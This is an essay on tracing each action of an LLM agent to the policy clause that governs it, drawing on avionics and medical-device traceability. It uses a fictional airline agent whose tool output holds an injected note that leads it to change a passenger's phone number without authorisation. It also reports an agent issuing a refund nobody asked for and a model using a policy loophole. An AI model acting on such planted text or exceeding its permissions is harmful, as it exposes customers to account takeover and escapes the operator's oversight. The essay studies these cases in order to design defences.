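# Tracing each action of an AI agent back to the instruction that governs it

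## What it means to trace an agent's action to an instruction

In software and systems engineering, requirements traceability means linking each requirement to the work that fulfils it, and each piece of work back to the requirement that led to it. Safety standards for avionics and medical device software require these links.

The same practice might suit AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out steps such as looking up records, sending messages or moving money. When an agent refunds a customer, the company may later have to say which rule allowed the refund. Tracing the action to an instruction means recording a link between the refund and the rule's text, in a form that somebody else can check.

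### What happens in an agent run

According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an agent consists of a model, a set of tools and a set of instructions. The tools are functions that the model can call. The instructions usually reach the model in a system prompt, which the operator (the company deploying the agent) writes. The model receives the system prompt first, followed by the user's request.

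The agent then works in a loop. The model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which names a function and gives the values to run it with, such as "cancel booking" and a booking number. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the function and appends the result, or tool output, to the text the model has received so far. The model then produces its next step from the longer text. The operator's rules, the user's wishes and the contents of a database therefore all reach the model as text in one sequence, and a sentence in a database record can cause the model to act.

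Here, an agent run is one execution of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the last action. OpenAI's software ends a run when the model replies without calling a tool, which is too short for tracing because a conversation with a customer may contain many replies. An action is a step in which the agent reads from or changes something outside itself, usually through a tool call. Actions that change something, such as a refund or a deletion, are called write actions.

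An agent's account of its work is separate from what it actually did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, which is checked by looking for the reservation in the database.

### One cancellation, twelve tool calls

Suppose an airline runs a customer-service agent under a policy of 40 numbered clauses. The case is fictional, but its rules have close counterparts in the policy that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, published for a simulated airline, as part of a benchmark for agents that talk to customers. Three clauses matter most:

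- Clause 3: before any database change, the agent must list the details and obtain the passenger's explicit yes.
- Clause 22: the agent may cancel a booking less than 24 hours old, a flight that the airline itself has cancelled, a business-class ticket, or a trip whose insurance covers the reason for cancelling.
- Clause 27: refunds go to the original means of payment.

A passenger writes that she booked a flight by mistake this morning and wants to cancel it and get a refund. The agent makes eight reads, including the passenger's profile, the booking file and the payment record. It asks whether it should cancel the booking and refund $340 to the card she paid with, and she says yes. The agent then takes four write actions. It cancels the booking, refunds the $340, sends a confirmation and changes the phone number in her contact record.

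The phone number came from a note in the booking file, not from anyone in the conversation. Someone had written that the passenger had a new number and that the contact record needed updating. No clause in the policy mentions contact records. The twelve tool calls would be the same whether a colleague at the airport wrote the note and the number is right, or a thief wrote it to have the passenger's security codes sent to another phone.

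The airline also can't count on its booking system to catch a mistake. The benchmark's policy includes a warning to the agent that the system doesn't check the cancellation rules, so the agent has to make sure they apply before it makes the call. Because the rules exist only as text, whether the agent follows them in a given run depends on how the model interprets them.

### Links in both directions

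The specification is everything the agent was told by those entitled to instruct it. Anthropic calls these parties the model's "principals" and lists three: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. In the airline's case, the specification consists of the 40 clauses and the passenger's request. A clause is one numbered instruction in the specification, small enough to cite alone. The governing instruction of an action is the clause that requires, permits or forbids it. A trace link is a recorded connection between an action, or part of one, and its governing instruction.

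A reviewer can follow such links in either direction. The reviewer can take each of the twelve tool calls and look for the clause that governs it. An action with no such clause is an untraced action. The reviewer can also identify which of the 40 clauses applied to this run and check what the agent did about each. A clause that applied but got no response is an unfulfilled instruction.

Tracing from actions to clauses catches different faults than tracing from clauses to actions. If the agent had never asked for a yes, the cancellation would still link to clause 22 and the refund to clause 27, so a reviewer working only from the actions could easily pass both. A reviewer working from the clauses would reach clause 3 and find nothing in the run that satisfies it. However, someone who went through the cancellation and refund clauses could find them all satisfied and never notice the changed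 phone number.

The change to the phone number in the contact record counts as untraced because no instruction calls for it or allows it. The agent did break clause 3, which covers any database change, because the passenger agreed only to a cancellation and a refund. But clause 3 is about how to make changes and gives no reason to make any particular one. If it counted as the reason for this change, every database change in every run would trace to it.

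The standard is looser for reads. There may be no clause telling the agent to open the payment record, but the agent can't follow clause 27 without knowing how the passenger paid. OpenAI expects its models, when they work as agents, to fill in such details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. A reviewer who demanded an explicit instruction for every lookup would raise so many false alarms that the phone number would be hard to notice among them.

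Even when a clause governs an action, finding it takes interpretation. In the benchmark's airline policy, the confirmation rule covers updates to the booking database and lists the kinds in brackets: booking, modifying flights, editing baggage, changing cabin class and updating passenger information. Cancelling isn't on the list, but *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives this clause as the correct source for a cancellation, which is surely the sensible reading but still a matter of judgment.

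*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a harder case. The same policy forbids modifying a basic economy flight but leaves open whether an agent may cancel the flight and book another, which has the same effect. A clause might permit each of those actions, even though together they amount to something the airline ruled out. An agent that takes both is not obviously in the wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy for one of the benchmark's flight-booking tasks. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, served the user better.

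### Governing, influencing and supplying a value

"Why did the agent do that?" can mean at least three things, and the answers often differ. One meaning is which instruction governed the action. Another is which text in the context influenced the model, meaning that the model would have been less likely to take the action without it. A third is argument provenance, which is whether the values in the action came from the user, a tool's output or the model itself.

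The passenger's request called for the refund, clause 27 determined where the money had to go, and the payment record supplied the $340 figure. It is harder to say what influenced the model. The passenger's yes is the natural guess, but only an experiment on the model could confirm it. With the phone number, the note both influenced the model and supplied the number, and no instruction governed the action.

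Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 audit questions about recorded agent runs to test this separation. One example is also a cancelled flight, where the decision to cancel rests on the policy and the user's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the user's request. Their program ranks the earlier steps of a run by how likely each is to be the source. Its score is the average of one divided by the correct step's rank, so a score of 1 means the correct step always came first. In one experiment, they kept the run and the action fixed and changed only the question. With the original question, the score was 0.671. When they asked about a different relation, such as the origin of a value instead of the policy basis, but still marked against the original answer, the score fell to 0.355. Marked against the new question's answer, it was 0.695. So the program's ranking depended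 on the question, not just on which steps looked important in the run. The researchers selected the 40 runs in this test because the two answers differed, so the test doesn't measure how often they differ in ordinary use.

Influence has a more mechanical definition. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal a finished run to the model one component at a time and measure, after each, how probable the model finds the action that the agent eventually took. The influence of component *i* is the change it brings:

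gain(*i*) = log p(action | components 1 to *i*) − log p(action | components 1 to *i* − 1)

A component with a large positive gain probably drove the action. The researchers then remove sentences from that component one at a time to see which ones produce the effect.

In one case constructed by Qian and colleagues, the operator had told a family-finance assistant to be extremely frugal, but it recommended a $1,000 ergonomic chair. The component with the highest score was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive gaming laptop had turned out to save money and bring in extra income. The strongest influence on the advice therefore conflicted with the instruction that governed it. Qian and colleagues constructed only eight such runs, which is enough to show that the governing instruction and the strongest influence can differ, but not how often they do.

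They also describe a customer-service agent that receives a question about a late parcel and issues a refund nobody asked for, because it has a stored memory of an earlier refund that earned a high rating. This case is hard to fit into the scheme in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which treats every action as the consequence of an instruction from the principal, the system prompt or retrieved content. The memory of a high rating doesn't instruct the agent to do anything. For record-keeping, the scheme also uses "instruction" for any text that prompts an action, whoever wrote it. By that usage, the note in the booking file is an instruction, and a record naming it as the source would be accurate.

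The note lacks the authority to direct the agent. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the system first, then the developer, then the user, and tool outputs last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a policy with a similar effect, which bars an agent from carrying out a consequential action on its own when the instruction came from retrieved content. Under that rule, the agent would have had to stop before changing the phone number. But the rule depends on identifying what influenced the action, so it would not prevent the unrequested refund, which had no instruction behind it.

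Even when we know what influenced an agent's action, the governing clause still seems necessary for holding someone to account, because an unauthorised refund stays unauthorised however well anyone explains the model's behaviour. The clause is less useful for predicting the next run. If the agent refunded the card because it was the first payment method in the file, the link to clause 27 is still correct but gives little reason to expect the next refund to comply. Liu and colleagues claim only that the links they recover describe what the visible history contains, not the computation inside the model.

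### Why the log is not enough

Engineers also use "trace" to mean a record of an agent's run. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace as the end-to-end log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. A company can have a complete log of every run without having linked any action to the clause that governs it.

The airline's log would contain the refund call, the amount, the card, the time and probably the full text of the policy, but not which of the 40 clauses governed the call. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) says that many systems produce logs, but fewer preserve an answer to the question "who was allowed to do what under which authority?" The order of events doesn't show that the note influenced the phone-number change either, because the rest of the booking file also came before the change.

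Values can be traced to the wrong step, even though they look easier to trace because a reader can search the log for them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a shopper asked the agent to find an address in past orders so as not to have to type it out. The postcode 77242 first appeared in a tool output at step 12. The agent used it to update one order at step 17 and the shopper's profile at step 18. When Liu and colleagues used their own program to find the source of the profile's postcode, it picked step 17, which only repeated the postcode, instead of step 12.

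*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording agent runs, explains why logging alone cannot close this gap. The harness can record that a step used one item and produced another. But a person or a model has to compare a text with an action to judge whether the text supports it. Finding out whether the text influenced the action usually takes an experiment, in which someone removes the text and runs the step again. The agent can name its own reasons, but Wang and colleagues rate such declarations as the weakest kind of link, since a model may cite a passage it did not use. Their scheme has nine types of relation between the parts of a run, and none of them is permission or obligation. The nearest is "support", which also covers a document backing up a factual claim.

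According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an auditor verifying the claim that an agent follows a given policy needs the text and version of the policy in force, as well as the record of the agent's actions. If a required field is missing, the record can't settle the question, and the verdict is "undecidable", not "compliant".

The airline's log of twelve tool calls looks like a routine cancellation, but it includes one change that nobody authorised. To trace the twelve actions to 40 clauses, a person or a program might have to consider 480 pairs, even before looking at the values inside the calls. An engineer who links a piece of code to its requirement can keep that link until one of the two changes. But the agent produces a new set of actions for every cancellation, and because its behaviour varies from run to run, the links from this passenger's case can't simply be copied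 to the next.

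## How avionics and medical device software are traced, and what carries over

Avionics engineers trace their software before the regulator approves the aircraft. Makers of medical devices do much the same, but they also trace from the harm a device could cause.

### From system requirement to test result

The main avionics standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It is still the current version, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. Its use is voluntary. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that airborne software meets the rules, but under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a developer who chooses this way must follow it in full. The European regulator's text closely matches the FAA's.

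The standard has developers link six kinds of item. Take a fictional airliner that has to warn its crew when the cabin loses pressure:

1. System requirement: the aircraft warns the crew when the cabin altitude (the height at which outside air would have the same pressure as the cabin) rises above 10,000 feet.
2. High-level requirement: the software turns the warning on within two seconds of the cabin passing 10,000 feet, and off again once the cabin is below 9,500 feet.
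3. Low-level requirements: read the sensor four times a second; turn the warning on after three readings in a row above 10,000 feet; turn it off after three in a row below 9,500 feet.
4. Source code: a short function that does these things.
5. Test cases: for example, feed the function three readings of 10,100 feet and check that the warning comes on.
6. Test results: pass or fail.

High-level requirements describe what the software does, and low-level requirements describe how, in enough detail that a programmer can write the code without further information. Every item links up to whatever it serves and down to whatever implements or tests it. A requirement may link to several pieces of code, and a piece of code may link to several requirements.

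NASA's *SWE-052*, the space agency's own rule on two-way tracing, comes with advice to keep the links in a matrix, which the team fills in from left to right as the work proceeds. Late in the project, the matrix for the pressure warning might look like this:

| Low-level requirement | Source code | Test case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sensor four times a second | Lines 10–18 | T1 | Pass |
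| Warning on after three readings above 10,000 ft | Lines 20–27 | T2 | Pass |
| Warning off after three readings below 9,500 ft | None | None | None |
| None | Lines 29–33: warning off while someone presses the test button | None | None |

A reviewer who starts from the requirements finds that nobody wrote code for the third one, so the warning would never go off again. Both tests passed, so a test report alone would look fine. A reviewer who starts from the code finds five lines that no requirement accounts for. An engineer probably added them to silence the alarm during bench testing, but they could let a stuck button hide a real loss of pressure. The tests don't catch this because the people who wrote them worked from the requirements, none of which mentions the button.

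NASA calls an item like those five lines an "orphan." The project team and its assurance staff discuss whether the software needs it. If it does, they add the missing requirement.

### Requirements that arise along the way

Now suppose the pressure sensor stops sending readings. The high-level requirement doesn't cover this, so the designer adds a low-level requirement to keep using the last reading. This is a derived requirement, which means it arises during software development and either has no parent requirement or adds behaviour beyond what the parent specifies.

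DO-178C allows derived requirements, but developers must pass each one, with the reason for it, to the people who assess the whole aircraft's safety. For example, a software designer might reasonably keep the last sensor reading during a brief dropout. A safety engineer would see that if the sensor failed at a normal cabin altitude, the software would keep reporting "normal" while the cabin lost pressure.

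In 2003 a group of certification authorities issued a position paper on applicants who put both levels of requirements into one document without marking which was which. These applicants left out the links between the levels and didn't report their derived requirements. Some discovered late in the project that they couldn't show compliance and had to repeat work. The standard permits a single level of requirements where programmers can write the code directly from it, but those requirements must then meet the objectives for both levels.

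### How the work scales with the harm

The amount of evidence required depends on the worst effect a software failure could have. DO-178C expresses this as a software level. Each level has a number of objectives, which are results the developer has to demonstrate, such as that the source code traces to the low-level requirements.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
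|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |

A fifth level, E, covers software whose failure has no effect on safety, and has no objectives. "With independence" means that whoever checks an item can't be the person who wrote it. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B but 12 more that need an independent check, so it mostly adds independent checks. The amount of work drops most between Levels C and D.

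NASA also varies the required links by software class. Classes A to C need six kinds, including links from requirements to design and from design to code. Class D needs only three kinds, which connect requirements to hazards, verification and known defects.

Level A also requires the developer to find and verify any object code that doesn't trace back to the source code. Object code is what the computer runs. A compiler produces it from the source code and may add instructions that match nothing the programmer wrote, such as extra error handling. A developer who traced only the source code would miss them.

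Trace links also help when software changes. When developers modify software that the FAA has already approved, the agency expects a change impact analysis, in which they work out what the change affects and what they have to verify again. Some of this is easy to automate. For example, jamb, a tracing tool for medical software, stores a fingerprint of the requirement's text with each link. According to jamb's *Traceability Requirements*, when someone edits the requirement, its text no longer matches the stored fingerprint, and the tool marks the link as suspect until a person has reviewed it.

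### Medical devices: starting from the hazard

The corresponding standard for medical devices is IEC 62304. Its current edition, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), combines the original 2006 text with an amendment. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, reported that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft of a replacement, which might not be published until 2029.

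IEC 62304 assigns software to one of three safety classes based on the worst harm it could contribute to, after accounting for protections outside the software. Class A software either can't contribute to a hazardous situation or leaves only an acceptable risk once those protections are in place, according to Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62304?* Class B is for software that could contribute to a non-serious injury, and Class C is for software that could contribute to a serious injury or death. Developers must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, so they can't justify a lower class by arguing that a fault is unlikely.

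For classes B and C, developers also have to trace from hazards. OpenRegulatory, which publishes templates for device makers, lists the steps. The developers identify the parts of the software that could contribute to a hazardous situation and work out how. They then define a measure to control each risk, verify it and document the links. For a fictional infusion pump, one such chain might be:

- Hazardous situation: the pump delivers a drug at 55 millilitres an hour instead of 5.
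- Software item: the keypad module.
- Cause: the module registers one key press twice.
- Risk control: the pump refuses any rate above the limit for that drug until a nurse has entered it a second time.
- Verification: a tester enters 55 and checks that the pump doesn't start.

Tracing from hazards can find faults that tracing from requirements can't. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* separates harm caused by a coding error, like the double key press, from harm caused by an error in the specification, where the software responds to an input in a way nobody foresaw. With a specification error, the code may match its requirements perfectly, so a matrix of requirements and code has no empty cells. To find the error, somebody has to start from the patient and ask what could go wrong.

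In the United States, device makers submit this evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell most higher-risk devices. In its guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), the FDA suggests numbering each item so that a reviewer can follow a hazard to the software requirement that controls it, then to the design specification, and then to the unit, integration and system tests. It also says that every software requirement should be traceable. These are recommendations, and a manufacturer may meet the legal requirements in another way. The guidance is older than the FDA's current quality regulation, which has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, so the agency tells manufacturers to check the new rule as well.

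The FDA has two documentation levels: Enhanced, for devices where a software flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, and Basic, for most others. At the Basic level, the manufacturer submits the system test protocol and report but keeps the detailed design specification in its own files. At the Enhanced level, it also submits the design specification, with links to the requirements, and the protocols and reports for the unit and integration tests.

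The FDA assesses risk before considering any risk controls, while IEC 62304 takes into account controls outside the software. The same software could therefore need different documentation under each, as StarFish Medical's *How the FDA’s new guidance on software documentation changes current requirements* pointed out when the guidance was still a draft.

The FDA also wants developers to write the design specification before they start programming and to use it as a guide, so that they have few ad hoc decisions to make. If a manufacturer compiles its design records long after the work, the FDA may doubt that the manufacturer had the design process under control.

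### Fitting an agent run into the chain

A clause in the airline's policy resembles a high-level requirement because it specifies what the agent should do but leaves out most of how to do it. The passenger's request resembles one too, but it arrives after the agent is in service, and nobody reviews it first.

The low-level requirement has no good counterpart in an agent. For clause 22, which allows the agent to cancel a booking less than 24 hours old, such a requirement might read: take the booking time from the booking file, subtract it from the current time, and call the cancellation tool if the result is under 24 hours. In certified software, one person would write this down and, at the higher levels, another would check it. The agent's model works out these steps itself during the run, so a run consists almost entirely of the ad hoc decisions that the FDA wants engineers to minimise.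 The model may write out reasoning that looks like a low-level requirement, but nobody approves it before the action, and the next run may contain different reasoning or none.

DO-178C's exception for a single level of requirements suggests that a policy clause needs no low-level requirement if the action follows from it without further information. Clause 27, which sends refunds to the original means of payment, and the 24-hour rule in clause 22 both come close to meeting this test. But clause 22 also lets the agent cancel a trip if the insurance covers the passenger's reason, and two careful people could disagree about whether it does. A link from a cancellation to that part of the clause leaves a gap much like those the authorities objected to in 2003, because nobody has recorded the decision that the insurance covers the reason.

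An agent's action is more like one execution of a program than like its source code, although actions and source code both result from instructions. The pressure-warning function runs four times a second, or 14,400 times an hour. Engineers trace the function rather than each execution, because the function determines what happens every time it runs. An agent's actions depend on the model's parameters and the text it receives, and nobody can point to the parameters that implement clause 27, so each action has to be traced instead.

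The policy text is more like what DO-178C calls "parameter data items" in avionics than like source code. These items, such as configuration files, influence what the software does without changing its code. Developers must verify the file together with the code, or else test the code for every range of values that the file could contain. An airline can do something like the first by testing its agent with the exact policy it will use, and repeating the tests whenever someone edits a clause. It can't do the second, because sentences don't have a range of values to cover. Text outside the policy can also change what the agent does, as the note in the booking file did, though nobody would think of that note as configuration.

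The airline usually buys the model from another company, and medical device makers also use components from outside suppliers. The FDA calls a component "off-the-shelf software" when the manufacturer doesn't fully control its life cycle, and IEC 62304 requires developers of Class B and C software to evaluate the supplier's published list of known faults. A model developer can publish known weaknesses too, but these are mostly tendencies, so the airline can't look up whether one will affect tomorrow's cancellations. When the supplier replaces the model, any behaviour might have changed. A change impact analysis can't rule anything out, so the airline would have to retest everything.

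### What an airline could take over

Both searches for gaps still work for an agent. An untraced action corresponds to the code for the test button, and an unfulfilled instruction to the missing code for switching the warning off. Every requirement for the pressure warning needs code, but most of the airline's 40 clauses have nothing to do with a particular passenger, so a reviewer searching from the clauses must first decide which ones applied. A reviewer who wrongly excludes a clause will miss any gap there.

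Tracing from hazards may be even more useful to the airline, because staff can do it before the first run. If they had started from "a thief receives a passenger's security codes", they would have reached the contact record and found that no clause protects it. By tracing the run, they can find the changed phone number only afterwards.

The principle of scaling effort to harm carries over, but the numbers of objectives don't, because they count the results of a development project. The airline would also have to grade tools or actions instead of the whole agent, since the same agent looks up departure times and moves money. The airline would be wise to follow the FDA in judging the harm before counting any protections, and to borrow the assumption that the software will fail. Otherwise somebody will argue that a tool needs little checking because the model has never misused it. Grading should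 also consider indirect consequences. For example, changing a customer's phone number could send the airline's security codes to the wrong person.

Independence is harder to define for an agent. If the agent names the clause behind its own refund, it is checking its own work, which DO-178C rules out for 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A. A second model could do the check, but another copy of the same model would probably misread clause 22 in the same way. Calling that copy a separate reviewer would satisfy the wording of the rule without providing the protection it is meant to give. Avionics developers may replace a human check with a tool if they can show that the tool is reliable enough, a process called tool qualification.

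Agents also need something like derived requirements. When the airline's agent opens the payment record, it acts on a derived instruction, "find out how the passenger paid". The specification doesn't include this instruction, but the agent needs it to fulfil the specification. The agent can't justify the new phone number by deriving an instruction to keep contact records up to date, because it can cancel the booking and refund the money without touching the contact record.

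Avionics adds a referral to somebody who knows the wider system. The agent's designer might think that updating a phone number is good service, just as the software designer thought that using the last sensor reading was good enough. In avionics, the referral happens before the aircraft flies, and the safety engineers can spend a week on it, but an agent derives instructions in the middle of a conversation. The airline could have the agent stop and ask a person before any write action that comes from a derived instruction, and let it go ahead with reads.

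### One analysis for every flight, or one for every run

The avionics developer does one analysis, and it covers all future flights of that version. It shows that whatever the software does on a given flight, it does by running code that somebody linked to a requirement and reviewed. Fully traced software can still misbehave, because an error in the specification can pass through every level of requirements with all its links intact. But a full trace of one agent run gives no comparable assurance about the next run, when the booking file may contain a note unlike any the airline has seen.

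A defender of tracing can reply that aviation examines individual flights too. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and many airlines search the data from ordinary flights for departures from set limits, such as an approach that was too fast. Business process analysts use a similar method called conformance checking, comparing a log of events with a model of the permitted process and listing the differences. On this view, the agent is more like the crew than the avionics. Pilots also interpret a manual and choose their actions on each flight, and nobody expects to trace those actions in advance.

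This is a fair description of what tracing an agent can do, and it makes the method look worthwhile. But in aviation, the recorder supplements certified software and licensed pilots. An airline that only traces its agent's finished runs has the recorder without those safeguards, so it will learn about the phone number after the thief has the codes. That may be good enough for a mistaken refund, which the airline can reverse.

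Records of many runs do give some evidence about future ones. If *n* runs contain no unauthorised write action, and future runs resemble them, the airline can be 95% confident that the true rate *p* is below the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

So 3,000 clean runs would support a rate below about one in 1,000. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than roughly one in a billion flight hours, and showing that this way would take about three billion clean hours. This is largely why they look at how developers built the software instead of relying on its record. The airline's estimate also fails if future runs don't resemble past ones, and they won't if a thief is trying different notes until one works.

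Conformance checking also requires rules precise enough to compare with a log. A program can check the 24-hour rule from two timestamps. To check whether the insurance covered the passenger's reason, it would need a list of covered reasons, which the airline's policy doesn't include.

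## Preparing the specification, and handling actions it does not mention

Before an airline can trace its agent's actions, someone has to rewrite the policy so that a reviewer can cite each instruction separately. Clause 22, for example, gives four grounds for cancelling, so a link to the clause would not show which one applied.

### From policy sentences to clauses

A citable clause contains one instruction and has a number, a version, a type and a rank. The type records whether the clause requires, permits or forbids an action. The rank decides which clause wins when two of them conflict. Here are the airline's three main clauses before and after a rewrite:

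| Before | After | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 3: Before any database change, list the details and obtain the passenger's explicit yes | 3.1: Before changing a booking, payment or contact record, tell the passenger what will change | Requires |
| | 3.2: Do not make a change unless the passenger has said yes to that change | Forbids |
| 22: May cancel a booking less than 24 hours old, a flight the airline has cancelled, a business-class ticket, or a trip whose insurance covers the reason | 22.1: May cancel on request if less than 24 hours have passed since the booking time in the booking file | Permits |
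| | 22.2: May cancel on request if the airline has cancelled the flight | Permits |
| | 22.3: May cancel a business-class ticket on request | Permits |
| | 22.4: May cancel on request if the trip is insured and the reason is on the list of covered reasons | Permits |
| | 22.5: Do not cancel on any other ground | Forbids |
| 27: Refunds go to the original means of payment | 27.1: After a cancellation under 22.1 to 22.4, may refund the amount paid | Permits |
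| | 27.2: Send any refund to the payment method recorded for the booking | Requires |

Some of this was missing from the old text, though most readers would have filled it in without noticing. Clause 22 never forbade cancelling on other grounds, and Clause 27 determined where refunds go but didn't allow any. Clause 3.2 now ties the passenger's consent to a particular change, so her agreement to the refund can't be treated as agreement to change the phone number.

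With a link to 22.1, the reviewer also knows to check two timestamps. Clause 22.4 refers to a list of covered reasons, which the airline still has to write. Passengers will give reasons that only partly match an entry, so applying the entries will still take some judgment, but the reviewer can compare the agent's decision with the list.

The rewrite makes the policy longer. Three clauses became nine, and at that rate the airline's 40 clauses would become 120. A reviewer of the twelve tool calls would then have 1,440 possible pairs of call and clause to check instead of 480. Each pair should take less thought, though, and a program can check some of them without the reviewer.

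OpenAI's ordering of sources already puts the operator's policy above the passenger's request, but the airline needs to resolve conflicts within the policy. *Requirements analysis*, an article about Amazon's coding tool Kiro, gives an example from an order system. One rule requires the system to backorder out-of-stock items, and another forbids all backorders. Always giving prohibitions priority by default would resolve the conflict, but it would also remove the first rule without notice, and someone presumably wrote that rule for a reason.

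Ranking the clauses doesn't help with loopholes such as cancelling a basic economy flight and booking another. No two clauses conflict in this case, so the airline can close the loophole only by adding a clause.

Clause numbers have to stay fixed. If the airline inserts a clause after clause 9 and renumbers the rest, last month's refunds recorded under clause 27 will appear to fall under whichever rule now has that number. A new clause should get an unused number, and a deleted clause's number should never be reused. An edited clause keeps its number but gets a new version, and each run records the versions in force when it began.

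The passenger's request also has to be turned into clauses, usually by a model during the run. Her message contains two instructions, to cancel the booking (P1) and to refund it (P2). Her statement that she booked it this morning is a factual claim that the agent has to check against the booking file. Her later "yes" (P3) permits the agent to cancel the booking and refund $340 to her card. The cancellation has more than one governing instruction, since P1 calls for it and 22.1 allows it. The P numbers apply only within this conversation, so a link to one also has to include an identifier for the run.

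Even professionally written specifications contain mistakes. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or specification, including contradictions in the policy and ambiguous descriptions.

### How coding tools number requirements

Programmers have started to write specifications in this form because a coding agent given a vague request makes many decisions that nobody reviews. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro turn a request into requirements, then a design, then a list of tasks for the agent.

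Spec Kit's template, as Mintlify reproduces it, numbers requirements FR-001, FR-002 and so on. Each one begins "System MUST", and the writer marks anything unclear as needing clarification. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* sets out nine steps for a production feature, starting with a "constitution", a file of project-wide rules. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* describes these rules as non-negotiable, so Spec Kit has a simple ranking of instructions. After drafting the specification, the tool prompts the user about gaps and adds the answers to the draft.

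Once the tasks exist, a command called "analyze" compares them with the requirements. In a copy that Reimes added to a software project, the command instructs the model to flag requirements with no task and tasks with no requirement, the same two searches that avionics reviewers make. After the agent has written the code, another command, "converge", compares the code with the specification and adds a task for each gap.

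Kiro uses a sentence pattern called EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. A requirement reads "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]", and Kiro's *Feature Specs* lists traceability among the benefits. Kiro also derives general properties from the requirements and tests them with hundreds or thousands of random inputs. In one example, the property that a parking system never issues the same ticket number twice is linked to Requirement 1.2, which it validates, and to Task 3.2, which implements the test.

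An airline copying the pattern would need to add "may" to "shall" and "shall not", because the pattern has no word for permission. If clause 22.1 read "the agent shall cancel", an agent that persuaded the passenger to keep her booking would leave the instruction unfulfilled.

Kiro's method for finding ambiguity would transfer more easily. A language model translates the same requirement into formal logic several times, and a solver groups the logically equivalent translations. If nearly all of them agree, Kiro accepts the majority reading. If a few readings dominate, it asks the user to choose between them, for example whether "remove the record" means erasing the record or only hiding it. If the translations mostly disagree, somebody has to reword the requirement.

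Kiro looks for missing requirements by starting from a successful outcome and checking what could prevent it. For a rule about deleting a property listing, this raised the number of criteria from five to eight. The new ones covered active leases, a listing that doesn't exist and a user who backs out. An airline that did the same for refunds would soon ask what happens when the original card has expired. The solver can also find situations that no rule covers. According to Kiro, some of these can't occur, but the solver reports them because the model of the domain lacks facts that people seldom write down, such as that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it.

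*DO-178C Traceability* describes a Spec Kit extension for regulated software that divides the work differently. The model drafts the requirements and tests, people review them, and ordinary scripts compute which requirement links to which test. The same inputs always give the same matrix of links, and the version-control system Git records every change. But the scripts only match identifiers. In the article's example, a model writes 250 milliseconds where the correct threshold is 150. All the links would still be in place, and only a human reviewer could catch the mistake.

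These tools link requirements to tasks, tests and code. An agent may run dozens of commands to complete a single task, and the task's link to a requirement doesn't show that each command was justified.

### When no clause fits

Users state goals and leave the procedure to the agent. The passenger asked for a cancellation and a refund, and the agent made eight reads that nobody had mentioned. Some write actions also go unmentioned. For example, if none of the airline's clauses covered confirmation messages, the agent should probably still send one.

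It helps to separate an action that matches no clause from one on which two clauses conflict. Amazon also has a tool that translates policies into logic. Its documentation, AWS's *Address failed automated reasoning tests*, lists one result for text that matches nothing in the policy and another for rules that contradict each other. An airline would fix a contradiction by ranking the two clauses, and it has four options for an action that no clause covers.

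The airline could add a broad clause 41 that lets the agent take any reasonable step to help the passenger. Every action would then have a governing instruction, including recording the new phone number, since keeping a customer's details current looks helpful. The count of untraced actions would fall from one to zero, although the agent had done the same things.

Finding a link multiplies the odds that an action was authorised by

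P(link | authorised) / P(link | unauthorised)

If reviewers could find a clause for 95% of authorised actions and 5% of unauthorised ones, this ratio would be 19, and a link would be good evidence. With clause 41, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is also 1 and a link doesn't change the odds. Kiro's search for gaps ignores rules that always apply for much the same reason, because a blanket rule doesn't define what should happen in a particular case.

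A prohibition can be broad without causing this problem. "Never reveal another passenger's data" applies to every run, but an action that breaks it is still easy to identify. To test a permission, the airline can ask its staff to name a tool call that it wouldn't cover. If nobody can, the permission is too broad to trace actions to.

**A derived instruction, logged with its reason.** The agent could record what it inferred and which clause made this necessary. For the payment record, the entry might read:

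- Derived instruction: find out how the passenger paid.
- Parent: clause 27.2, version 1.
- Reason: 27.2 sends the refund to the recorded payment method, which the booking file doesn't show.
- Action: open the payment record.

This takes little effort, but the agent writes the reason itself, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. For the phone number, it might write that the booking file needed updating. A reviewer should therefore check whether the agent could have fulfilled the parent clause without the action, however convincing the reason sounds. The entry for the phone number fails this test because the agent could have fulfilled the clause without that action.

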